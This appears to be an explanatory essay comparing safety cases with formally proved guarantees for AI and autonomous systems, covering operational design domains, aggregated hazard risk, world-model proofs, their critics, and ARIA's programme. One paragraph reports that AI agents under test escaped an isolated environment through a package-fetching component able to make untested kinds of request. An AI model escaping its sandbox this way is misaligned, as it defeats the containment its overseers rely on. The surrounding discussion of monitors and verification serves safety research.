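Koopman and Widen object that engineers have often used an operational design domain (ODD) to narrow the question of safety. The safety case for an aircraft can rely on the pilot to avoid extreme weather. A driverless car has no pilot, so its safety case must also cover enforcement of the ODD and the fallback if the car leaves it.

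They also criticise the common practice of judging each hazard separately. Suppose a developer accepts any hazard with a risk below 10⁻⁶ per hour and finds 40 hazards with a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ each. Every hazard passes, but their combined risk is 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the target of 10⁻⁵. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronic systems, does not explicitly require it.

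Even a low total risk may not be enough. Koopman (2024) defines a system as acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. Some constraints can concern who bears the risk. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. The risk formula would not reveal this concentration, because it gives only an average.

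One weakness of safety cases is that UL 4600 leaves developers to define what "safe" means for their product. The evidence is also never conclusive, including the two main kinds that the textbook chapter *Safety* describes, field trials and records of a careful engineering process.

### The case for proved guarantees

Some researchers consider this kind of evidence too weak for the most dangerous AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testers can always miss a failure and that an attacker may be better at finding it. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers had a better theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade.

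The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the chance that it does not. For a braking car, the world model might include the weakest deceleration the brakes can achieve, and the specification might be that the car never hits a stationary obstacle.

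This approach still uses operational limits. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the system meets its full specification in the scenarios the world model covers and a smaller core specification outside them. Run-time monitors and a backup controller manage the switch between the two, much as in the Simplex architecture.

The proof is valid only relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a system with a proof of safety over *n* steps will be safe in the real world with a probability of at least

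*(1 − ε)ⁿ*

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If the model is wrong at one step in a million, the guaranteed probability of a safe hour's drive is only 96.5 per cent. To guarantee a risk below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the model could be wrong at no more than about one step in 3.6 billion. The true risk may be much lower than the formula suggests, since many model errors do no harm, but the proof does not establish this.

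### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that mathematicians can prove things about symbols but not about physical machines. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered only certain software bugs, not the landing itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

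Hatfield-Dodds makes a related complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend that time studying the threats directly.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues that a model can be useful without being exact, but it must be *sound*, meaning that every claim in it is true. For example, a model might give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, without predicting its value. Similarly, engineers do not need to predict the grip of every stretch of road if they can safely assume that the brakes always achieve a deceleration of at least 3 metres per second squared.

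The reply adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This fairly answers the objection that models are imperfect, but it does not help with the oil on the road, where the explicit assumption about grip is false. A run-time monitor might detect the error once the car starts to slide, but by then the car may be unable to stop in time.

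Steve Omohundro, another co-author, responds in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design systems from the start so that proofs are possible, rather than having to verify arbitrary existing systems. A commenter agrees that this works for a program's own behaviour, such as never running two motors in opposite directions, but says it is far harder to prove that a program will not harm anything else, because a seemingly harmless request could trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. The proof would need a description of every system the program might affect.

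Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, help to locate the disagreement. One accident is enough to prove a system unsafe, but for a system with endlessly many possible inputs, no number of successful tests can prove it safe. A mathematical proof can, because it covers all the inputs at once. It still depends on four things that it does not establish:

- The program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs.
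- The underlying mathematical theory contains no contradictions.
- The formal definition of safety matches what people mean by it.
- The real system can do nothing that the model leaves out.

Many projects can share the same proof checker and theory, so both get a lot of scrutiny, but engineers have to check that the model matches reality separately for each system. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment through a component for fetching software packages. The component could also make other kinds of request, which the tests had not covered. Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on the same incomplete understanding of the component would have been valid, and that the agents would still have escaped.

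Finding proofs has become much easier. In October 2026, OpenAI published about 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with versions that a computer can check, whereas Dickson had expected AI to be of little help with formal verification until it was too late. A shortage of people who can write proofs is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2024, but describing the physical world correctly is still difficult.

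The main public programme based on these ideas has changed accordingly. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) first sought guarantees for the control of physical systems, but ARIA (2025) describes a broader set of tools that also covers software and hardware. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan as of May 2026, Ammann reports that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann also expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

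The two camps are closer than their arguments suggest, because a proof can serve as evidence in a safety case. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees can apply to only some parts of a system. In a system with a hard limit, the best candidates for such guarantees are the switch and the backup controller, which engineers already verify in the Simplex architecture. Engineers cannot prove in the same way that the limit's variables capture every hazard, so they still need tests, incident reports and people who keep looking for hazards the variables miss.
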